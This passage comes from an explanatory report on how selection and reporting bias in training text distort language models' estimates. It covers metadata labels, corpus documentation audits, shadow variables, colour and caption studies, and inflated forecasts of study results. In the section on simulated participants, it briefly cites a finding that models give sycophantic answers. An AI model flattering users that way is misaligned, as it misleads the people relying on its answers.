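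Real names may matter more for accounting for selection than for general benchmarks. An essay about how business magazines choose their subjects can help a model interpret a profile only if the model can connect the two, which is harder when a random string replaces the real name. The ablation doesn't test this, since its benchmarks mostly cover general knowledge and common sense.

Labels also let users ask for a particular kind of source. When Gao and colleagues put a trivia site's address above a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 54.7 to 60.9 percent. When they instead used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, accuracy fell to 53.6 percent. A user might similarly put a statistical office's address above a question about bakeries and get the 10 percent from a government table instead of the 64 percent from magazines.

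This works only if the corpus contains such a table. Gao and colleagues found that invented web addresses could also improve answers, so a label can lead a model to imitate a document that doesn't exist. A user who named a nonexistent register of failed bakeries might well get a precise figure with no data behind it.

Labels can even make it harder for a model to work out which source unlabelled text came from. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Half of the training strings carried labels showing which grammar produced them. In testing, the models had to complete unlabelled strings grammatically, given only the beginning.

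| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Partial labels (3 of 5 levels) | Full labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the prediction into two steps. With x for the prompt, y for what follows and j for the label,

P(y | x) = sum over j of P(y | x, j) × P(j | x)

Training with source labels makes it easier to learn P(y | x, j), how text from a known source continues, but makes the model worse at P(j | x), working out the source from the text. Only a long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this.

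This could be a problem for ordinary users, who often ask short questions that don't resemble any particular source. Gao and colleagues gave their models five worked examples before most test questions, so their gains came mainly from long prompts. Artificial grammars are much simpler than language, though, and a total failure on short prompts seems unlikely in a large model. Higuchi and colleagues found that training with labels made no significant difference to calibration when they tested the models without labels. But that test used strings from the same grammars as the training data, so it could not have detected an error due to selection.

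### Disclosing what a corpus contains

Developers could also publish what their corpora contain, so that others can judge which answers to distrust. *What Carries Forward?* audited the documentation of 41 releases from 17 families of openly available models, up to August 2026. It scored each release on 24 yes-or-no requirements about training data, computing power and methods, and the average score was 8.9. Fully open releases, which provide training code and data, averaged 16.1, while those that provide little beyond the model itself averaged 5.2. Part of this gap results from the scoring method, because access to code and data counted towards both the score and the classification.

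Later releases were often less well documented. Documentation scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in 6. Of the 41 releases, 37 gave the size of their training data, but only 2 met the requirement for describing its mix of languages and only 3 met the one for subject areas. The first Llama model's report named its data sources and said how heavily each was sampled, but later Llama reports did not.

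Some unmet requirements matter less than they seem to. For example, none of the 14 fully open releases met the audit's standard for languages, but an outsider with access to their data could count the languages. The audit also gave no credit for partial information and didn't cover models that developers offer only as a service.

Disclosure would let an analyst undo the later stages of selection. Suppose a developer repeated every trade magazine article three times in training and used every newspaper article once. The training data would then contain 265 accounts, and 212 of them, or 80 percent, would describe survivors. An analyst who knew how often each type of article was repeated could recover the 64 percent in the original articles. The analyst could not get from 64 percent to 10 percent, because the developer doesn't know which firms the journalists ignored.

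Publishing a table of sources also doesn't change the model's weights or answers unless someone acts on the information. Defenders can reply that the table makes other remedies possible. An auditor who learns that a corpus contains almost no Portuguese knows to collect a reference sample in Portuguese, and a developer can put the table into the model's prompt or a later training set. The model could then at least warn users about subjects on which it has few sources, though it would still have to recognise when the warning applies.

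### Random samples as a reference

The most direct way to measure the effect of selection is to randomly sample the target population and find out what happened to each member. An investigator could draw 100 of the 1,000 firms from a business register and check whether each still exists. About 10 would, giving a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 17 percent. Unlike the earlier range of 4 to 31 percent, this interval narrows as the investigator collects more data.

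A sample like this could be used as a benchmark to detect the overconfidence that a test on documented firms misses. Developers could also train on it. An answer of 10 percent would then minimize average log loss, because the training examples would represent the population the question is about. The sample would also reveal the reporting ratio of 16, like the government table in the earlier example.

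Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small random sample with many model predictions. The analyst averages the model's predictions over the whole population, measures their average error on the random sample, and subtracts that error. If the model predicts 64 percent for every firm and its predictions are on average 54 points too high on the sample, the corrected estimate is 10 percent. A model whose predictions varied with the firms' actual prospects would give a more precise estimate than the sample alone.

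All of this assumes that the investigator can find out what happened to nearly every firm in the sample. If the owners of failed firms don't answer letters, the sample is selected again, as happened in the Indian telephone survey. A random sample also covers only one population. Developers couldn't afford one for every question people ask a language model, so they would have to choose subjects where errors do serious harm or where they suspect strong selection.

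### Reading text about the missing cases

Sometimes nobody can observe the missing outcomes, but there is text about the cases. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies customers who chat with a company's support service and then may or may not rate it. The company has a transcript of every chat, so a language model can read each one and estimate, for example, whether the customer's problem was solved. The paper uses these estimates as a "weak shadow variable" to limit what the missing ratings could be.

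The firms can show how this works. Suppose all 1,000 have customer reviews online, and a language model reads the reviews and labels each firm "busy" or "quiet". Among the firms with accounts, it labels 80 percent of survivors and 20 percent of failures busy. Among the 875 firms without accounts, it labels 187 busy, or 21.4 percent. If the labels relate to survival in the same way in both groups, then the share s of undocumented firms that survived must satisfy

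0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.214

This gives an s of about 2.3 percent, or 20 firms. Adding the 80 documented survivors gives 100 of 1,000, which is the true rate. The analyst did not need to know how journalists choose. The labels were wrong for a fifth of the firms, but these errors did not distort the estimate because the analyst could measure them on the firms with known outcomes.

With more possible outcomes, the data usually give only a range. For each possible reading f and outcome y,

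missing cases with reading f = sum over y of (observed cases with reading f and outcome y) × w(y)

Here w(y) is the number of missing cases for every observed case with outcome y. Each reading supplies one equation. If ratings run from 1 to 5 and the reading is only yes or no, there are two equations for five unknowns, and many solutions fit. A computer finds the lowest and highest average rating among the solutions in which no w(y) is negative. The variable is "weak" because Chen and colleagues don't require it to be informative enough to give a single answer, and a useless reading leaves the worst-case range as wide as before.

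The method assumes that, among cases with the same outcome and recorded features, the reading is unrelated to whether the outcome is observed. An instrument is roughly the reverse, since it affects selection but not the outcome. The observed data can't confirm this assumption about the reading. If journalists prefer to write about failures whose shops stood empty, the undocumented failures will look busier than the documented ones. If the model labelled 25 percent of them busy instead of 20, the same calculation would put the survival rate at about 17 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for violations of the assumption of a chosen size and reporting how much the range widens.

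A language model may recognise a firm from the accounts that made it famous and label it busy for that reason, regardless of its reviews. The label would then depend directly on selection. Removing names from the reviews should reduce this risk.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, all rated by human annotators. They used language models playing different customers to simulate who would leave a rating, and hid the other ratings. The readings cut the width of the range for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23 on the five-point scale, and the midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average. Simple yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest ranges. Readings that took the customer's personality into account risked breaking the assumption, since personality also affects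 who leaves a rating.

Real customers may choose whether to respond for reasons that the simulation didn't include, so the improvement in practice could be smaller. The result is still encouraging for a language model that can look things up. Such a model could read reviews of firms that no journalist covered and use them to correct an estimate based on the firms that journalists covered.

### Cases that nobody recorded

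Using shadow variables requires some text about each missing case, and drawing a random sample requires a list. Neither is available for a bakery that appears in no register and has no reviews, so critics can fairly say that there is no record to add.

People can start recording things that still happen. An investigator can walk down every street in a sample of towns and count the bakeries, including those with no trace online. Bisht and colleagues suggest filming laboratory work and asking experienced researchers to annotate it, which would capture some tacit knowledge at considerable cost. They also suggest using scientific simulators to generate failures. A simulator can generate as many failures as a developer wants, but only of kinds that follow from its builders' assumptions.

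Missing information is harder to add when it concerns the past. If no tax roll, court file or letter mentions the medieval bakers who went bankrupt, a historian can only reason from similar towns with better archives. If there are no such towns, added evidence can at most establish how much is missing, and a model should then give a wide range.

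## Evidence on ordinary facts that people seldom write down

People seldom write down that they breathe all day or that most ripe bananas are yellow. Such facts are also easy to check, so they make a good test of whether models only reproduce the proportions in their training text. If they do, larger models should keep misjudging these facts, but if models learn why people write what they write, the errors should shrink as the models grow.

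A model's best guess improves if it names yellow instead of green as the usual colour of a banana. Its spread of probability improves if it gives each colour about the right share, or if its range for an uncertain rate is wide enough to include the true value. A model can improve one without the other, and many of the studies measured only one.

### Why people leave out the obvious

Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners assume that a pencil is yellow, so people mention its colour when it is blue. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for the resulting gap between text and reality. They also attributed the gap to people writing about what interests them.

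In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and people wrote about somebody's head over 1,000 times as often as about somebody's gallbladder.

Official crash counts allow a rough estimate of a reporting ratio. In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often (603,933 mentions to 269,158). That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 2.7 per motorcycle crash, a ratio of about 2,700. The ratio in the example of the firms was 16. The true ratio for crashes could be quite different, since the text also covers other years, other countries and fiction.

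People still imply obvious facts that they seldom state. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to collect information on how often people do ordinary things. A reader can therefore learn some of what is usual from remarks about the unusual, which must be possible if text describes its own omissions.

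### Small models and the frequency of murder

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether neural networks did better than word counts. They estimated how often 20 actions and events occur in an average American life, from blinking to being murdered. They then recorded the scores that three early language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___".

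Shwartz and Choi tested the spread of probability by measuring each source's divergence from the real frequencies, where zero is a perfect match. Word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so all three models were further from the real frequencies than the counts were. BERT gave being murdered 5.2 percent of its total score and breathing 2.0 percent, while word counts gave them 3.0 and 0.35 percent. BERT's ratio of murder to breathing was therefore smaller, but it exaggerated murder even more.

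These scores may not be estimates of frequency, as Shwartz and Choi acknowledge, and *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against treating a model's word probabilities as the probabilities of events. The result fits the log-loss argument, since people rarely write "the person is breathing", but it doesn't show how a model would answer if asked directly how often people breathe.

Shwartz and Choi also tried to detect unstated expectations from the way people write about exceptions to them. Someone who finds a bug in her cereal will probably lose her appetite, so "yet she did not lose her appetite" should sound more natural than "yet she did not pour the milk". Adding such sentences to a test of likely causes and effects lowered the accuracy of four of the five models. Models of that generation were not sensitive enough to the word "not" to use these clues well.

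### Colours, from small models to large ones

In another test, Shwartz and Choi hid the colour word in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and had models choose among 11 colours. They counted an answer as right if it matched the hidden word. The larger version of BERT was right 56 percent of the time, and 70 percent after training on 1.2 million similar sentences. But the most common colour for a banana in Wikipedia was green, so a model could raise its score by copying the reporting bias more closely.

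In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) instead asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of the 11 colours, then converted the ratings into shares. Yellow's share for lemons, for example, was 73 percent. These shares describe people's impressions, which may differ somewhat from the true frequencies.

The word counts came mainly from a large collection of digitised books, where "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers gave a colour in about 6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20 percent of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

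Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only models, measuring both their best guess at an object's colour and how they spread probability across colours. For objects with one typical colour, the best version of each type of model named the right colour 34 to 43 percent of the time, while picking the colour most often paired with the object was right 44 percent of the time. The models' rankings of the colours agreed more with word counts (a correlation of about 0.63) than with people (about 0.40). GPT-2's best guesses were almost as good as those from word counts, but its probabilities were clearly further from people's. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models that learn only from text.

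A year later, much larger models did far better on the same objects. Liu and colleagues gave models the sentence "It is known that most bananas have the color ___", usually after a few worked examples. The table shows some of their results with five examples. A rank correlation of 1 means two sources rank the colours in the same order.

| Source of the answer | Parameters | Right colour, all objects | Right colour, objects with one typical colour | Rank correlation with people | Rank correlation with word counts |
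| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | – | 36.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 20.5% | 19.7% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 63.1% | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 43.8% | 53.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

This is good evidence against the claim that larger models must go on misjudging obvious facts. However, the improvement was mostly in the models' best guesses. The largest models' rankings still agreed with word counts nearly as well as with people's rankings. Without worked examples, the largest GPT-3 named the right colour for 71 percent of objects with one typical colour, but its rankings for those objects agreed more closely with word counts (0.62) than with people's rankings (0.51). Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the models gave each colour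 the right share of probability.

Smaller models from later years still show the influence of text frequencies. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), models made more mistakes on questions about what one sentence implies when the right answer went against word frequencies. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) tested how well four models of up to 8 billion parameters could put internal representations into words. Larger imbalances in training frequency made biased colour answers more likely, but predicted individual answers only slightly better than chance.

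Models also distinguish possible events from impossible ones more reliably than likely events from unlikely ones. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that five models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". The models less consistently rated a nanny tutoring a boy as more probable than a boy tutoring a nanny. Models can also fail to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), they often gave a higher probability to an impossible event whose words suited the context than to a possible event whose words did not. Mistral NeMo, a model from 2024, gave the possible event the higher probability in only 31 percent of these pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

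### Learning the answer or correcting for selection

Liu and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned how people use words like "most". Writers mention green bananas, but they seldom write that most bananas are green. A children's book that says "bananas are yellow" also gives the answer directly. A model that learned from such sentences would be right about bananas without knowing why people write about green ones, like a model that copies the firms' survival rate from the government table.

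Books mention green bananas about 4.3 times as often as yellow ones. If four in five bananas are yellow and the rest are green, writers must be about 17 times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green as when it is yellow. A model that had worked out this ratio could use it to estimate how common each colour is in an unfamiliar fruit, even if nobody had stated the answer, as long as writers treat the two fruits alike. It would still need a clue to which colour is the exception, perhaps from writers who describe the fruit as "still green". A model that had only learned that bananas are yellow would have no such ratio to use.

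The colour studies can't separate these two explanations, because they used familiar objects whose colours someone has surely written down. They show that a large corpus often contains the right answer and that large models can find it, but this is weak evidence that the models correct for selection.

### What image captions leave out

Captions are a harder case because the missing information may be rare in all of them. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are in it. Following Grice, Kamath and colleagues predicted that people writing captions would seldom mention where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before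 or after.

They confirmed this in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, and then tested models on all four kinds of information. They also paid people to caption 100 photographs under different instructions. The two models in the table are a small and a much larger version of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

| Kind of information | Share of LAION captions | Small model's score | Larger model's score | Score from guessing | Captions per 100, ordinary instructions | Captions per 100, when asked for all four kinds |
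| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 0.1% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25% | 8 | 14 |
| Number | 1.7% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 11.1% | 23 | 39 |
| Absence (negation) | 0.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 25% | 2 | 52 |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50% | 2 | 44 |

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size and amount of training. Counting improved with scale, but they extrapolate that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Negation barely improved, and the other two skills did not improve at all. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores, so speakers of other languages probably leave out much the same things.

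These results measure something different from the colour studies, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A model that can't tell left from right lacks a skill, whereas one that labels bananas green has misjudged how often they are that colour. The training method may also be partly responsible. OpenCLIP can usually match a photograph of a cat and a dog to its caption without using the words "left of", so its training does little to teach it what they mean.

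The paper's title also claims more than its evidence supports. Some models with undisclosed training data did very well. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored 98 percent on position and 97 percent on before and after, though only 65 percent on negation. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this performance came from scale and how much from data that developers collected for the purpose.

The experiment with instructions is more convincing because the photographs were the same each time. People could easily supply the missing information when asked. However, asking for positions and numbers did little to increase mentions of absence or of before and after, and requiring captions of at least 50 words produced none.

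Kamath and colleagues could not afford to train a model from scratch on such captions, so they trained an existing model on 26,000 further examples. Of these, 39 percent involved counting and came mostly from a counting dataset. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after training on the same number of ordinary examples. This modest gain supports the view that missing information must come from outside, which also means that somebody has to know what is missing before they can ask for it.

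### Risks and base rates in newer text models

Causes of death would be a natural test for text models, because dramatic deaths get more attention than ordinary ones. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared deaths in films with the ten leading causes of death in the United States and found that films strongly overrepresent suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents. A model that learned these proportions would overestimate how common both are. But national mortality tables are public, so a model could also give the right ranking from memory.

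Psychologists' tests of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events as likely because examples come easily to mind, don't answer the question either. The version in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) puts a recent example into the prompt and measures how the model's estimate changes. It therefore measures the effect of the prompt, not the effect of years of news coverage in the training text.

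A better approach is to ask models for figures that probably nobody has published. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) calculated 178 such figures from large datasets by combining conditions at random. One example is the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Models had to give a full probability distribution for each figure. Their best guesses were about as accurate as an estimate based on five random members of the group, and confident answers were only slightly more likely to be accurate.

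Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with survey data on how outcomes vary across groups of Americans, such as the share of people of each age who have ever used marijuana. A score of 100 meant that a model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the survey data, and 0 meant they were no better than uninformed guesses. On the simpler tasks, the best open model scored 22 when the researchers read its probabilities for "yes" and "no" to a question about one person. When they asked for the probability directly, the best score was 41. Asking about the world evidently gets a better answer than reading word probabilities, as *Express Your Doubts* would suggest.

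But even the better scores were poor. On harder tasks with several conditions, giving every group the national average would have scored 46, and none of the models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did much better. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) found a similar problem when four models simulated people answering mental health questionnaires. Their 28,800 answers did not match the pattern in any real population.

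In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest in these studies. They asked 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, and required a best guess and a 95 percent interval for each. Larger models guessed much more accurately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23 percent of the true value, compared with about 91 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model. More reasoning made no consistent difference.

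On American health statistics, the models underestimated common conditions, so their median estimate was 18 percent when the true median was 40 percent. Reporting bias could explain this, if people write less about a condition that many of their readers share. But models may instead give low numbers when they are unsure, as Hobor and colleagues suggest. The researchers did not compare each error with how much people write about the condition, which would be necessary to tell the two explanations apart.

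Web search did not reliably help. It made the estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro significantly worse on a small set of questions. In the study by Plečko and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 11 tasks both with and without web access. Search engines find existing pages, and there may be no page that states the average for an unusual combination of conditions.

Hobor and colleagues fixed most of the overconfidence. They used the true answers to 30 percent of the questions to work out how much wider the intervals should be, then widened the intervals for the remaining questions by the same factor. In most cases, the widened intervals contained the true answer close to 95 percent of the time. The method doesn't change the best guess, so an estimate of 18 percent for a condition that affects 40 percent of people stays at 18 percent, with a wider interval. It also relies on true answers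 from surveys, and its guarantee holds only for questions similar to the ones with known answers.

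## Evidence on research and business results whose failures go unpublished

Unpublished failures are a harder test for models than obvious facts that people leave out. A failed experiment that researchers don't report may have no other record, whereas other writers have usually stated an obvious fact, such as the colour of a banana, somewhere. But investigators have sometimes been able to measure how results are selected for publication by looking at studies whose results could not affect whether they were published.

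### How few null results reach print

A registered report is a journal article that the editors agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Lee cites a comparison by Anne Scheel and two colleagues, who found positive results in 96 percent of 152 standard psychology papers and 44 percent of 71 registered reports. The odds of a positive result were therefore 24 to 1 in the standard papers and about 0.8 to 1 in the registered reports. If both groups tested similar hypotheses, positive results were about 30 times as likely as negative ones to end up in a standard paper. The true ratio may be lower, since researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

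In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract the main findings of about 100,000 political science articles from 156 journals. They counted a result as significant if it passed the usual statistical test for distinguishing an effect from chance, and as null otherwise. Among articles that used statistics, over 90 percent of abstracts highlighted a significant result and fewer than 2 percent reported only null results. They estimate that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to be published.

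A rough calculation gives a similar range. Among published results, the odds of significance are about 90 to 2, or 45. If 80 percent of all tests produced significant results, the odds before selection would be 4, and significant results would be about 11 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. If only 30 percent did, they would be about 105 times as likely. The second assumption is probably more accurate, because most political science studies are too small to detect the effects they test for.

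Much of this selection happens before an editor sees anything. Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. A developer who collected every rejected manuscript would still miss those results. Authors may also report null results in an article but leave them out of the abstract. Briggs and colleagues classified abstracts, so they could not detect these omissions. A model trained on the abstracts of paywalled articles but not their full text would miss these results too.

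Selecting for significance also exaggerates the published effects. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 2 percentage points, and many teams test it in surveys with a standard error of 1.5 points. An estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 2.9 points, which happens in about 27 percent of surveys. The average significant estimate is about 3.9 points, nearly twice the true effect. The excess is the standard error times the inverse Mills ratio from Heckman's model. A model that learned from these papers could therefore overestimate how often and how well interventions work.

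### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to summarise the distortion in one number, the "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true

Chauhan assumes that the psychology literature presents 92 percent of its hypotheses as successful and that 36 percent are true. The second figure comes from a 2015 project that replicated about 36 of 100 psychology studies. The gap between the two shares is 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates of the gap in other fields are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

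Despite its name, this number measures how often published claims are wrong, not how many null results are missing, because both shares refer only to published hypotheses. A field that published all its true discoveries and no null results would have a gap of zero. The accounts in the example of the 1,000 firms would also have a gap of zero because they are all accurate, even though they make survival look far too common.

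Replication is also an imperfect test of truth. A replication can miss a real effect, and a false finding can pass by luck. If a false finding has a 2.5 percent chance of producing a significant result in the original direction, then

replication rate = true share × power + false share × 0.025

Power is the chance that a replication detects a real effect. If power is 90 percent, a replication rate of 36 percent means that about 38 percent of the findings are true, and the gap is 0.54. At 60 percent power, about 58 percent are true and the gap is 0.34. The 36 percent replication rate may also be out of date. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a larger project covering economics, education, business, sociology and political science, with similar success rates across the fields. Using 50 percent instead of 36 would lower the gap to 0.42,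 although the two projects covered different fields.

Chauhan further argues that AI systems that do research will amplify the gap, because they may retrieve mostly positive papers, summarise them too confidently and then rate the resulting ideas too generously. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined multiplier of about 2.18. Nobody has measured these values in a working system. Chauhan calls them first-order estimates and chose them as cautious readings of studies on related biases. Chauhan also defines every multiplier as at least 1, which excludes systems that reduce the bias by looking for failed replications. Multiplying 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, which is impossible as a difference between two shares, so Chauhan treats it only as an index. Such systems may well amplify bias, but this calculation is not evidence that they do, because it assumes amplification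 from the start.

### Forecasts of survey experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments that were preregistered, meaning that the original researchers had recorded their plans in advance. Hewitt and colleagues described a participant and an experimental message to GPT-4, asked how that person would respond, and compared the average answers between conditions. The predictions for 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, and the correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data.

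The version later published in *Nature*, with 469 effects, also found high correlations for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training ended, so the model was not just reproducing results from its training data. But according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. The correlation doesn't reveal this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

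We would expect this error from a model that had learned from inflated published estimates. Selection nearly doubled the average effect in the example above, though the standard error there was chosen for convenience. Other causes could produce the same error. For instance, simulated participants may take in every word of a message that real ones skim.

Whatever the cause, researchers could correct much of the error by halving the predictions. To learn this correction, they would need results from studies that weren't selected for significance. The paper also found that averaging GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

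Other tests measured mostly whether models can rank effects or identify the right result. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large behavioural study and found a correlation with the actual effects of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, and it was about 78 percent accurate according to *The AI interviewer*. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that models identified the results of neuroscience studies 81 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for experts. When the right answers come from published papers, such scores are little help in judging whether a model accounts for selection, because a model that expects too many positive results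 will usually be right about a literature that overrepresents them.

### Simulated participants who vary too little

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 154 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. They randomly drew 50 suitable articles from five leading journals and collected 1.5 times as many responses as each original study. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0 percent of the significant main effects, in the same direction. But when the original study found no significant effect, GPT-4's answers showed one 71.6 percent of the time.

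A significant result in the simulation was therefore almost no evidence that people had shown the effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the 76.0 percent counts only effects in the right direction. The simulated effects were also, on average, 1.43 times as large as the original ones, and only 19 percent of the simulation's confidence intervals contained the original estimate.

Some of the original null results may have been wrong, since small studies miss real effects. The simulated samples were also larger, which made significant results somewhat more likely. Even so, the simulation made effects look more common and larger than the original papers did. Selection had presumably already inflated the effects in those papers, so copying their average can't fully explain the result.

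One possible explanation is that simulated participants are too similar to each other. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the same answer almost every time. Stanford University (2025) describes the same weakness in simulated subjects, along with bias and a tendency to give sycophantic answers. Psychologists usually divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers:

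standardised effect d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

With n people in each group, a difference is significant when d × √(n/2) exceeds about 2, where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. If the averages differ by 0.2 points, the standard deviation is 1 and each group has 100 people, d is 0.2 and the test statistic is 1.4, which is not significant. If simulated participants give the same two averages but with a standard deviation of 0.5, d doubles to 0.4 and the statistic rises to 2.8. The effect now looks significant and twice as large, although the simulation got both averages exactly right.

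Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this explanation on 14 studies that a large project had already repeated with people. They collected up to 1,000 simulated responses per condition from GPT-4o and three small open models at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects were larger than 4 standard deviations, and one reached 21.6. No effect in the human studies exceeded 2. Most effects shrank as the temperature rose.

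Changing the temperature doesn't change what the model learned from its training data, so publication bias can't cause the part of the inflation that changes with temperature. Cui and colleagues used a fairly high temperature of 1.0, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it. Low spread inflates effects measured in standard deviations but doesn't change the difference between the averages. If a model also predicts too large a difference in percentage points, low spread can't be the reason, and publication bias is one possible explanation.

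Saynova and colleagues also tested whether simulation could reveal which findings would fail to replicate. When a model reproduced an effect, human replications usually had too, and in most settings they always had, but the models missed many effects that had replicated. Among results with at least ten usable studies, the best was an F1 score of 77 percent for Mistral 7B (F1 combines the share of "replicable" predictions that were right with the share of replicable studies found). Calling all 11 of those studies replicable would have scored 78 percent. The whole set included only five failed replications, too few to settle whether models recognise unreliable findings.

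### Models seldom propose that nothing will happen

Publication bias may also affect which ideas a model suggests. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the research question and surrounding facts from each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They removed passages that gave away the authors' hypotheses, then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses.

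They then counted substantive null hypotheses, in which the researcher actually predicts that an expected effect is absent. "This drug does not slow the disease" is an example if most people in the field think it does. Authors proposed such a hypothesis in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so much less often. For 90.6 percent of the papers whose authors had proposed one, no model did. The models still proposed them less often than authors did when given more of the paper or allowed to search the web.

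Bao and colleagues suggest the file drawer, the habit of leaving null results unpublished, as one possible cause. Another is the tuning developers do after pretraining to make models agreeable. If tuning were the main cause, base models should propose more nulls than tuned ones, but they did not do so consistently. This makes tuning a less convincing explanation, but it does not show that the file drawer is the right one.

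How the researchers asked for ideas may matter more. A scientific puzzle is usually about why something happens, so a request to explain it implies that there is something to explain. Each model also proposed only as many hypotheses as the authors had stated, which left little room for less obvious options. The authors also had an advantage, because some of them may have written their hypotheses after seeing their data.

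A model may propose a hypothesis without expecting it to be true, just as a researcher who expects nine ideas in ten to fail may still propose only ideas that would be interesting if they worked. To learn whether publication bias has distorted a model's expectations, one would have to ask the model how likely each hypothesis is and compare its answers with results. Bao and colleagues had models rate hypotheses, and most ratings fell in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rated weak ideas harshly. When they encouraged one model to use extreme scores, the spread of its ratings increased by only 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 9. But they compared these ratings with experts' opinions, since nobody had tested most of the hypotheses.

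### A/B tests and the catalogue of winners

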